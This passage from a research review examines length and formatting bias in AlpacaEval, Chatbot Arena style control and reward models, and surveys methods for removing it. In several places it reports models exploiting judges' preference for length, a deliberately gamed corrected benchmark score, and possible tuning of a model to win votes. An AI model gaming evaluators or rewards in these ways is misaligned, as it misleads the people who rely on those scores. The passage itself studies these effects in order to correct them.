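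The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The same GPT-4 version, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model from Snorkel, entered with the best of 16 sampled answers to each instruction, wrote answers 28 per cent longer than the baseline's. It went from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent and dropped eight places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

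Across 38 models, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes, up from 0.94 before the correction, although the evidence of a real improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers, so a high correlation with their ranking can't show that the corrected score is free of length bias. The increase suggests that the judge's uncorrected preference for length matched the voters' preference poorly.

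A corrected score can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the short length and predicted a good result at equal length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

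Less artificial changes can also shift corrected scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits, and moved its corrected win rate between 23 and 29 per cent only by changing the limit. The paper argues that many questions have no obvious right length, and that a benchmark should state one in the instruction. Stating a length removes the need to guess what the user wanted, but it tests how well a model follows a limit more than how well it chooses a length itself.

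### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena calculates its scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In August 2024 its operators added four features of style to the calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

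Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, and $f_k$ is the answer's length in tokens or its number of markdown headers, bold elements or lists. The regression estimates every $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by $\beta$ alone. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2 per cent of their combined length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33 per cent. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both gaps of 20 tokens alike.

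LMSYS published these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one normalised unit is one standard deviation, a model whose answer is one unit longer than an equally strong rival's wins with probability sigmoid(0.249), or 56 per cent. The correction would therefore rate two models as equal if one won 56 per cent of the votes against the other with answers that were always one unit longer and had the same amount of markdown.

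A coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points on the arena's Elo-like rating scale. That is a large difference at the top of the table, where the four best models at creative writing were within seven points of one another on 22 November (Arena, 2026). The coefficient may have changed since 2024, but LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent advantage of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. This does not necessarily contradict the controlled study in which people chose the more structured version about nine times in ten, because those participants compared two rewrites of one answer and were told to consider formatting, while arena voters see answers that also differ in content. A small difference in the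 number of lists is also a much weaker contrast than a list against plain prose.

Style control changed the overall ranking as follows:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

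On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Users had wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and its style is at least part of the reason.

These ranks exaggerate some of the changes. Five models shared sixth place before the correction because the arena gave each model the best rank its margin of error allowed. A model could fall many places from such a tie after losing only a few points. In November 2025 the arena, then called LMArena, began giving each model a unique rank and the range of ranks its margin of error allows.

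### Tone, Llama 4 Maverick and the current rankings

The four features leave out much of what makes an answer appealing. Arena later tested a version that also counted emojis and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 78 per cent of their contests with negative ones and 64 per cent with neutral ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. When Arena added these features to the regression, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

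The model on a leaderboard may also not be the one that people use. The ratings in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* include an experimental version of Maverick, "llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental", while LMArena's analysis of votes from mid-2025 refers to "llama-4-maverick-17b-128e-instruct". If the two differ in style, the first model's rank is weak evidence of how well the second would do. The experimental version fell after the correction, which suggests that tone and formatting had helped it, but the fall can't show whether Meta tuned that version to win votes.

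Arena said it would soon add the tone correction to every category. But the vote data that LMArena released in July 2025 included only markdown and token counts for style control, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists no change to the style features. Based on public records, the standard correction still appears to use length and markdown.

Arena's main text ranking appears to use style control by default, though this is inferred from the changelog rather than stated there outright. In August 2025 the site switched its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry, without style control, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This implies that style control was already the default for chat, and no later entry reverses it. Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with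 and without the correction.

In May 2026 Arena added two variables unrelated to style to its regression. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into contests between two models, and found that voters in those contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had written the earlier part of the chat. The regression now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. Style control uses the same technique, but correcting for the left-right effect is much safer because an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect how useful it is, whereas a longer answer may well be more useful.

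Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also describes a style control for its leaderboard of user preferences. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, relies on signals that bullets and compliments can't easily improve, such as how reliably a model uses the command line. But in July Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of user preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can exaggerate a preference for length, so AutoEvals could favor longer answers more than the voters do unless Arena corrects for it.

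### What length may stand for

The main objection to all these corrections is that a longer answer may win because it is better. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let $d$ be the difference in length between two answers and $q$ the difference in their quality. Suppose that the log-odds of a vote for the first answer are $q + cd$, where $c$ is the voters' taste for length itself. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be better, so that $q = \beta_A - \beta_B + bd$. Then, leaving random variation aside,

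$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_A - \beta_B + (b + c)\,d$$

The regression can estimate only the sum $b + c$, so the same votes are consistent with two extremes. Voters may be rewarding empty length ($c = 0.249$, $b = 0$), in which case the correction should remove its effect. Or they may not care about length at all ($c = 0$, $b = 0.249$), in which case the correction takes away credit that the longer answers earned.

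The sum can be positive even when $c$ is negative. If arena voters dislike padding as much as the participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did, their positive length coefficient comes entirely from $b$. But arena voters may judge more hastily than paid participants, and nobody has measured how much of the 0.249 comes from each source.

The arena also applies a single length coefficient to every pair of models and every question, although an extra paragraph may improve a tutorial and worsen the answer to a simple question. AlpacaEval estimates a separate coefficient for each model, but if a model almost always writes far more than the baseline, the data contain hardly any of its answers at equal length, and the corrected score depends on the assumed shape of the length effect. If the model's answers are always longer by the same amount, the regression can't distinguish the effect of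 length from the model's general strength. The penalty on $\phi$ then assigns most of the advantage to strength, so the model keeps much of what it gained from wordiness.

The regression also doesn't predict what would happen if a developer trained the model to write less. The shorter answers might lose a useless introduction or a necessary warning, and the corrected score is the same either way. Habits that the regression leaves out, such as compliments and stock phrases, still count towards that score, so a developer who can no longer raise it with bullets might raise it with cheerfulness instead.

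A regression can still show which positions depend on style. ChatGPT-4o stayed first under every version of the arena's correction, so its lead didn't depend on how voters regarded length or markdown. Grok-2 mini fell in rank under all of them, and anyone who cites its original rank should mention the drop. Finding out why would take an experiment in which voters see versions of the same answer that differ only in length or layout. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such randomised trials.

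Even after a perfect correction for style, the scores would still rank models by preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. A developer who wants to know whether a model has become more accurate needs to test accuracy directly.

### How far voters agree

The style coefficients describe an average voter, and individual voters may have quite different tastes. According to Roongta and colleagues' paper on SlopBench, Garbacea and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to the votes of each of 115 arena users. The users' individual rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, and for 57 per cent of users the correlation was close to zero or negative.

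Those figures probably overstate the disagreement. Each person votes on a small share of the possible model pairs, so a ranking based on those votes is noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero even if everyone has the same tastes. The figures also depend on how the rankings are calculated. When Garbacea and colleagues used Elo ratings instead, the average correlation between each user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43.

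A correlation of 0.43 still allows for much disagreement, which a correction based on the average voter can't take into account. If some voters preferred long answers and others preferred short ones, their preferences would cancel out in the length coefficient, and style control would change almost nothing even though length had decided many of the votes. A reader who strongly prefers short answers would learn more from a ranking based on votes from people who share that preference.

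## Can the bias be removed from the reward?

A leaderboard can correct for style after votes are collected, but a developer who wants to stop a chat model from learning a habit has to correct the preference data or the reward. Several methods now bring a reward model's preference for lists or bold type close to zero with little loss of accuracy. A bias towards length has proved harder to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Some recent reward models penalise long answers so heavily that they are more likely to choose a wrong answer when the right one is long.

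### Deleting and rebalancing the pairs

OpenAI addressed its models' frequent mentions of goblins by removing the reward that favoured them. It could do this because the reward was for one optional personality. A developer can't remove the general reward for helpfulness, so the simplest repair in that case is to delete the preference pairs that might teach the bias.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by filtering the UltraFeedback preference data. A reward model trained on the unfiltered data chose the version with a list in 92.5 per cent of their counterfactual pairs and the version with bold type in 89 per cent, although UltraFeedback's format imbalances are fairly mild. When they deleted every pair containing a list or bold type before training, the figures fell to 52.5 and 49 per cent, close to an even split.

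The deletion removed 57 per cent of the pairs, and the new reward model was worse at picking the better answer. The team tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, leaving out the pairs in which only one answer had the format. Accuracy fell from 98.3 to 92.2 per cent on ordinary chat and from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent on safety. Having less data probably explains much of the drop. But answers to some kinds of question, such as requests for instructions, contain lists more often, so the deletion may also have left few training pairs for those questions. Deleting 57 per cent of the pairs at random would show how much of the drop came from having less data.

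Deleting the answers that show a bias can't work for length, because every answer has a length. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data instead. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, balancing discards 100 of the 300 pairs. It does the same for every other length difference, so length alone no longer predicts which answer is preferred.

They also tried random pairing, which adds pairs made from two different questions. The "winner" is an answer that lost its original comparison, and the "loser" is a winning answer to some other question. The reward model can get such a pair right only by checking which answer fits the question. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and, in brackets, the correlation between its scores and length:

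| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| With random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained, even though length should no longer have helped. Balancing worked best on Stack, which consists of technical questions. The reward model's accuracy fell there too, but PPO with the balanced model shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148. Simulated judges preferred these answers to those from standard PPO 57 per cent of the time.

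Random pairing didn't reduce accuracy on any of the three sets. On WebGPT, it shortened the final answers from 230 to 139 tokens, and they did about as well as the longer ones (a 49 per cent win rate). But on RLCD, the answers were longer than with the original data (112 tokens against 94) and won only 44 per cent of the time. None of the data repairs worked in all three settings.

### Penalising length

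A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract points for every token. Suppose the reward model gives an answer of $|y|$ tokens a score of $q + c|y|$, where $q$ is its quality and $c$ is the unearned bonus per token. With a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, the score becomes

$$q + (c - \alpha)\,|y|$$

The penalty removes the bias only if $\alpha$ equals $c$. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves some of the bias in place, and a larger one creates a bias towards short answers. In practice, $c$ is unknown, may differ between questions, and can shift during training as the policy's answers change.

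Singhal and colleagues scaled their length penalty to the spread of recent rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during PPO. On RLCD, training succeeded and answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but they won only 44 per cent of comparisons with standard PPO. The simulated judges may also favour longer answers, so the result could overstate the loss of quality.

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this by putting the penalty into the objective first and then repeating the derivation of DPO. With a penalty of $\alpha|y|$, the best policy is

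$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta\big)$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the logarithms of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those two answers. Only the last term is new. The plus sign looks wrong for a penalty, but it has the right effect. When the chosen answer is longer, the term makes the loss smaller from the outset, so the pair has less influence on the model. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and both logarithms are zero. Ordinary DPO then gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer has a weight of sigmoid(−1), or 0.27,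 and one whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. The model learns most from cases where people preferred the shorter answer.

Park and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Pythia 2.8B, using one dialogue dataset and one summary dataset. In the dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Although this gap was small, ordinary DPO led the model to write answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalised version, answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's.

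The penalty also did better than a stronger KL term. With GPT-4 as the judge, the penalised models' win rates at the same average length were up to about 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries. A stronger KL term keeps answers short by keeping the whole policy near its starting point, whereas a penalised model can still change a good deal in other respects without getting longer.

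On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and its win rate peaked at that point. The penalised run kept improving for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. These training curves fit the idea that models learn form before substance, and that blocking the easy gain from length leaves more of the training for harder improvements.

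The underlying bias remained, though. Park and colleagues compared the length of answers with the reward a DPO model implies for them, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. They found little or no correlation on the original preference data, but on the models' own answers, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in reward, even for models trained with the penalty. A developer who checks for length bias only on the training data could therefore miss most of it.

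A later paper, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how DPO computes the probability of long answers instead of adding a penalty. It reports that outputs became 10 to 40 per cent shorter and performance improved, especially on reasoning.

### A separate head for length or format

Penalties require a developer to choose how many points to deduct per token. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has the reward model learn this instead. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of one language model. One head gives a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. The method discards the length head after training.

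The two scores together have to explain the judges' choices, through the usual ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r^Q(y_w) + r^L(y_w) - r^Q(y_l) - r^L(y_l)\big)$$

A second loss decides which head learns what. With $\rho$ as the correlation across a batch of answers, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

Lowering this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. If judges chose an answer partly because it was long, the length head can account for the effect of length, so the quality head doesn't have to. A third loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they rely on different features of the text.

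Chen and colleagues trained the two-headed reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. In a small study, eight students compared answers from chat models trained with this reward and with an ordinary reward plus a length penalty. The researchers matched the models for average length, and the students favoured the model trained with the two-headed reward at every length tested.

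Despite the near-zero correlation, the repaired reward model still favoured length more than the human judges did. It chose correctly in 82.4 per cent of pairs where the better answer was longer, but in only 45.4 per cent of pairs where the better answer was shorter, up from 39.3 per cent before the repair. Since the longer answer was better in about 66 per cent of the test pairs, these figures imply that the reward model picked the longer answer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before.

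Both results can be true because the correlation is calculated across answers to many prompts, while a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. *One Bias After Another* warns that corrections based on a pooled statistic may not work for choosing among several answers to one prompt.

Zhang and colleagues extended the method to format by replacing answer length with the number of list items or bold words. They call the two scores "authentic" ($r^A$) and "disentangled" ($r^D$), and say they keep only $r^D$ for evaluation, but this appears to be a slip. Their loss trains $r^D$ to follow the format and $r^A$ to ignore it, so a reward model that kept $r^D$ would strongly favour lists. The published results show almost no preference for lists, which makes sense only if they kept $r^A$.

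| Measure | No repair | Deleting pairs | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the version with a list | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Chooses the version with bold | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% |
| Accuracy on ordinary chat | 98.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy on hard chat | 71.4% | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy on safety | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

The accuracy figures come from the four parts of RewardBench. The two-headed model removed about as much format bias as deletion did and kept its accuracy, apart from a loss of about one point on ordinary chat.

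Rare formats needed an extra step. Bold type appears in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, so many training batches contain hardly any, and a correlation computed from one or two bold answers is mostly noise. Without a fix, the chat accuracy of a reward model corrected only for bold dropped to 81.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the correlation loss in batches that had none, which brought accuracy back to 97.5 per cent. Other rare habits, such as using hashtags in history answers, would presumably need the same treatment.

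These figures describe the reward model, and a chat model trained against it could still pick up lists from its fine-tuning examples. The 50 per cent target is also doubtful. In the controlled study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. A reward model with no preference for lists would match those people's choices only about half the time, so a developer who wants to satisfy them should aim for their rate of preference. The developer might still aim lower if they think a quick comparison overstates the value of lists.

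### Counterexamples and their side effects

Bharadwaj and colleagues used people's own choices as the target. Their repair, counterfactual data augmentation, adds pairs in which the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. They started with pairs from the Skywork preference data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon, and the team trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one. To keep the data from becoming too artificial, they mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

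After further training on this data, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 per cent of test pairs, down from 39.4 per cent. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the average combines large gains on two features with losses on two others:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
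| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so any correction would move them away from human preferences.

The design of the new pairs makes this likely. The feature always appears in the losing answer, so the data trains the reward model to penalize it, when the aim is usually for the model to ignore it. Adding the feature to some winning answers could correct this. Where people do have a preference, as they do for structure, the proportion of winning and losing answers with the feature could match that preference. The study didn't test either option.

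### Removing a direction from the reward model

All the repairs so far involve retraining a model, but *One Bias After Another* describes one that works on a finished reward model. Before producing a score, a reward model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. If a simple property such as length corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, a developer can find that direction and remove it.

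To find the direction for length, the researchers gave the reward model short and long correct answers to the same mathematics questions. They subtracted the average hidden state of the short answers from that of the long ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $p$. The repaired hidden state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product $p \cdot h$ measures how far an answer lies along the length direction. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula removes that component completely, which is called null-space projection. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $p$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

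A reward model usually computes its score as $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a fixed set of weights. The repaired score is then

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

If $w \cdot p$ is positive, answers had been gaining points for length, and if it is negative, they had been losing them. The projection removes either effect, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias in advance. A length penalty, by contrast, can only push towards shorter answers.

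### Reward models that penalise length

The ability to correct in both directions mattered. For the main test, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each problem they kept one wrong solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words), then had the model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. They measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

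| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, has the familiar bias towards long solutions. It can't tell right from wrong when the solutions are of similar length, and it does well when the correct solution is long only because it is long. The four newer models are biased towards short solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the wrong solution 19 per cent of the time when the correct one was short and 44 per cent when it was long.

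*One Bias After Another* blames overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. Penalizing padding becomes harmful when the penalty outweighs correctness, because a policy trained on such a reward could score higher by leaving out steps that it needs. Preferring a short correct solution to a padded one is harmless. A developer who tracked only the average length of answers would not be able to tell the two cases apart and would see both as improvements.

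Removing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models and changed their accuracy on short solutions by at most a point. The padding may have introduced mistakes into some of the long solutions, and a reward model should score those solutions lower, but the recovery would be hard to explain if real mistakes had caused the loss.

Curation may not be the only cause. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model on mathematics with no length correction, and it also scored longer solutions lower. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and wrong solutions may ramble, so a reward model can learn to penalize length from mathematics data alone.

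On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of question, the same four newer models look biased towards longer answers, with correlations between reward and length from 0.27 to 0.47. Projection lowered DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. These results are consistent with the mathematics test, because longer answers may often be better in a mixed collection, and a reward model can score them higher for that reason while still penalising length when correctness is the same. A developer therefore can't tell from one correlation whether a reward model should be adjusted to favour shorter or longer answers.

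The test closest to actual use was best-of-n sampling with 64 answers per question. On general instructions, projection cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question from 0.10 to 0.04, and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. These gains are small, and for the general instructions the researchers had to find a new length direction from similar prompts, so a direction learned from mathematics doesn't work for every kind of prompt.

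The loss in accuracy was also small, with the RewardBench 2 average falling from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The paper's threshold for a meaningful loss is five points, but that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth reward models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points, which could lower its rank by a few places.

### Which biases resist a linear fix?

Projection works when a bias lies mostly along one direction that the reward model doesn't need for anything else, as with the bias against hedging. The five reward models were on average 22.6 points less accurate when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", and they usually preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. Removing one direction reduced this drop in accuracy to roughly zero. Some hedges are padding, but others warn the reader about a real doubt, and a reward that penalises both kinds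 trains a chat model to sound certain.

The same method worked less well on sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* added a user's suggested answer to each question, then removed the direction that separated agreeing from disagreeing. On one collection of tasks, in cases where Skywork-Qwen-8B would otherwise have been right, the rate at which it sided with a wrong suggestion fell from 36.5 to 16 per cent. But in cases where it would otherwise have been wrong, its use of correct suggestions also fell, from 57 to 16.8 per cent. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B became more likely to accept a wrong suggestion (88.7 per cent, up from 75.6). A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, so the direction for "agrees with the user" overlaps with the one for "is probably right", and removing the first damages the second.

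The other resistant bias, a preference for particular language models' styles, is closer to the lexical tics and stock constructions that readers complain about. The researchers estimated how much each answer resembled one language model's own writing by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. They then measured how this resemblance correlated with reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Every reward model tested therefore favoured some language models' styles and penalised others'.

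A model's style consists of many small choices that vary with the subject, whereas a bullet point is a single feature with an obvious marker. The paper argues that no single direction can capture style. A developer could still remove the directions for known tics one at a time, but the policy might then develop other tics that the reward model also scores highly.

### Learning what to ignore

Most of these repairs require a developer to name the bias first. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid that with a method called CausalRM. It compresses the hidden state into two parts, $z^c$ for the features that should cause a preference and $z^{n}$ for everything else, and computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. Training solves

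$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{n}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, computed from $z^c$. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts together to reproduce the original hidden state. The last term uses a second small network, the adversary, which is trained to predict the judges' choices from $z^{n}$. The reward model is trained to make the adversary fail, so that nothing useful for predicting preferences stays in $z^{n}$.

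In one test of stylistic bias, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on this data. At test time they added it to 30 per cent of both, so it no longer indicated which answer had been chosen. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. On mathematics, CausalRM gave short and long solutions almost the same average reward. PPO with CausalRM raised the chat model's accuracy on the main tests from 66.9 to 74 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent using the ordinary reward model.

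It's less clear why the method works. The objective doesn't mark the phrase as irrelevant. The phrase predicts the judges' choices very well in the training data, so the adversary should, if anything, push it out of $z^{n}$ and into $z^c$, the part that sets the reward. The limit on information in $z^c$ more likely explains the result. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no split into two parts, lost only 4 points in the same test, so most of the protection was available without the causal half of the design.

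Limiting the information a reward model uses can also fail badly. When Yang and colleagues used InfoRM to train a chat model on mathematics, the chat model's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 48 per cent while its predicted reward stayed high. Because such a method learns what to ignore, developers have no direct way to specify that lists are acceptable but compliments aren't.

### Written rules

Rubric-based rewards let the developer control what is rewarded. An LLM judge scores each answer against written criteria, and the score becomes part of the reward. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes rules against opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and against explaining why the answer is good.

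Such a rule can target habits that labellers miss because they judge one question at a time. A developer who has seen "Great question!" in thousands of answers can ban it. The rule also doesn't depend on finding enough examples of the habit in the data, which was difficult for bold type.

Its weakness is that it covers only the habits somebody has described. A policy that can no longer earn points with "Great question!" might switch to "You've touched on something important here", and whether that counts as praise depends on the judge. The judge may also have stylistic preferences, as GPT-4 Turbo did for all six formats in the controlled test, and these can affect how it applies the other criteria. A strict rule against hedging would be especially risky because current reward models already heavily penalise an honest "I'm not entirely sure".

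## Can a habit be suppressed by prompts, decoding or further training?

Most people who use a chat model can't change its reward, but they can tell it how to write. Someone who runs an open model can also control how it picks each word, or train it further. All three approaches can greatly reduce a habit, but they differ in their drawbacks and in how long the effect lasts. With each one, the model has to replace the suppressed words with others.

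### Asking the model to stop

Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, tried the simplest remedy on one of the best-known tics. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude wrote 72 short texts in Italian. Half of the prompts had an extra line, which told the model to write affirmatively and avoid phrasing such as "not X but Y". The table gives the number of these constructions per 10,000 words:

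| Genre | Ordinary prompt | With the extra line | Human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | about 14 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | about 12 |
| Advertising | 32.3 | 16.8 | no figure |

With the extra line, the two larger models stopped using the figure, and the smallest used it about half as much. Each model's result comes from only 12 texts, and the drop in advertising could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

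Boggia concludes that the line brings the models back to roughly the human rate, but the detector probably makes them look closer to that rate than they are. When two people checked its hits by hand, 82 per cent of those in model text were real corrections, compared with 17 per cent in human text, where "not X but Y" is usually a plain contrast. If the same rates hold for the argument texts, the prompted models made about 14 real corrections per 10,000 words, seven times as many as the human writers, who made about 2. However, the check covered only 26 passages of model text, and the detector missed about half of the real corrections.

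A blanket ban may also be wrong for some kinds of writing. In an English test, Claude used the figure about twice as often as human speakers in speeches, but only about a sixth as often as people in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. If the difference in informal answers is real, a standing instruction against the figure would make ordinary chat answers less like human ones.

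Length is easier to control with an instruction, because a word limit leaves little to interpret. In SlopBench, every model's median answer stayed under the limit. Instructions about format can fail completely. One Zephyr user asked for no "#" symbols and still got hashtags.

### Does naming a habit encourage it?

Many people believe that telling a chat model to avoid a habit backfires because the instruction mentions the habit. The idea has a parallel in psychology, where people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

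*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested whether an instruction can stop a model from using a particular word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, answered 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as what the capital of France is. It answered each question 16 times normally and 16 times with an instruction not to use that word. The model still gave the banned word in 44 per cent of its answers when its normal probability of giving that word was at least 80 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the normal probability was below 20 per cent.

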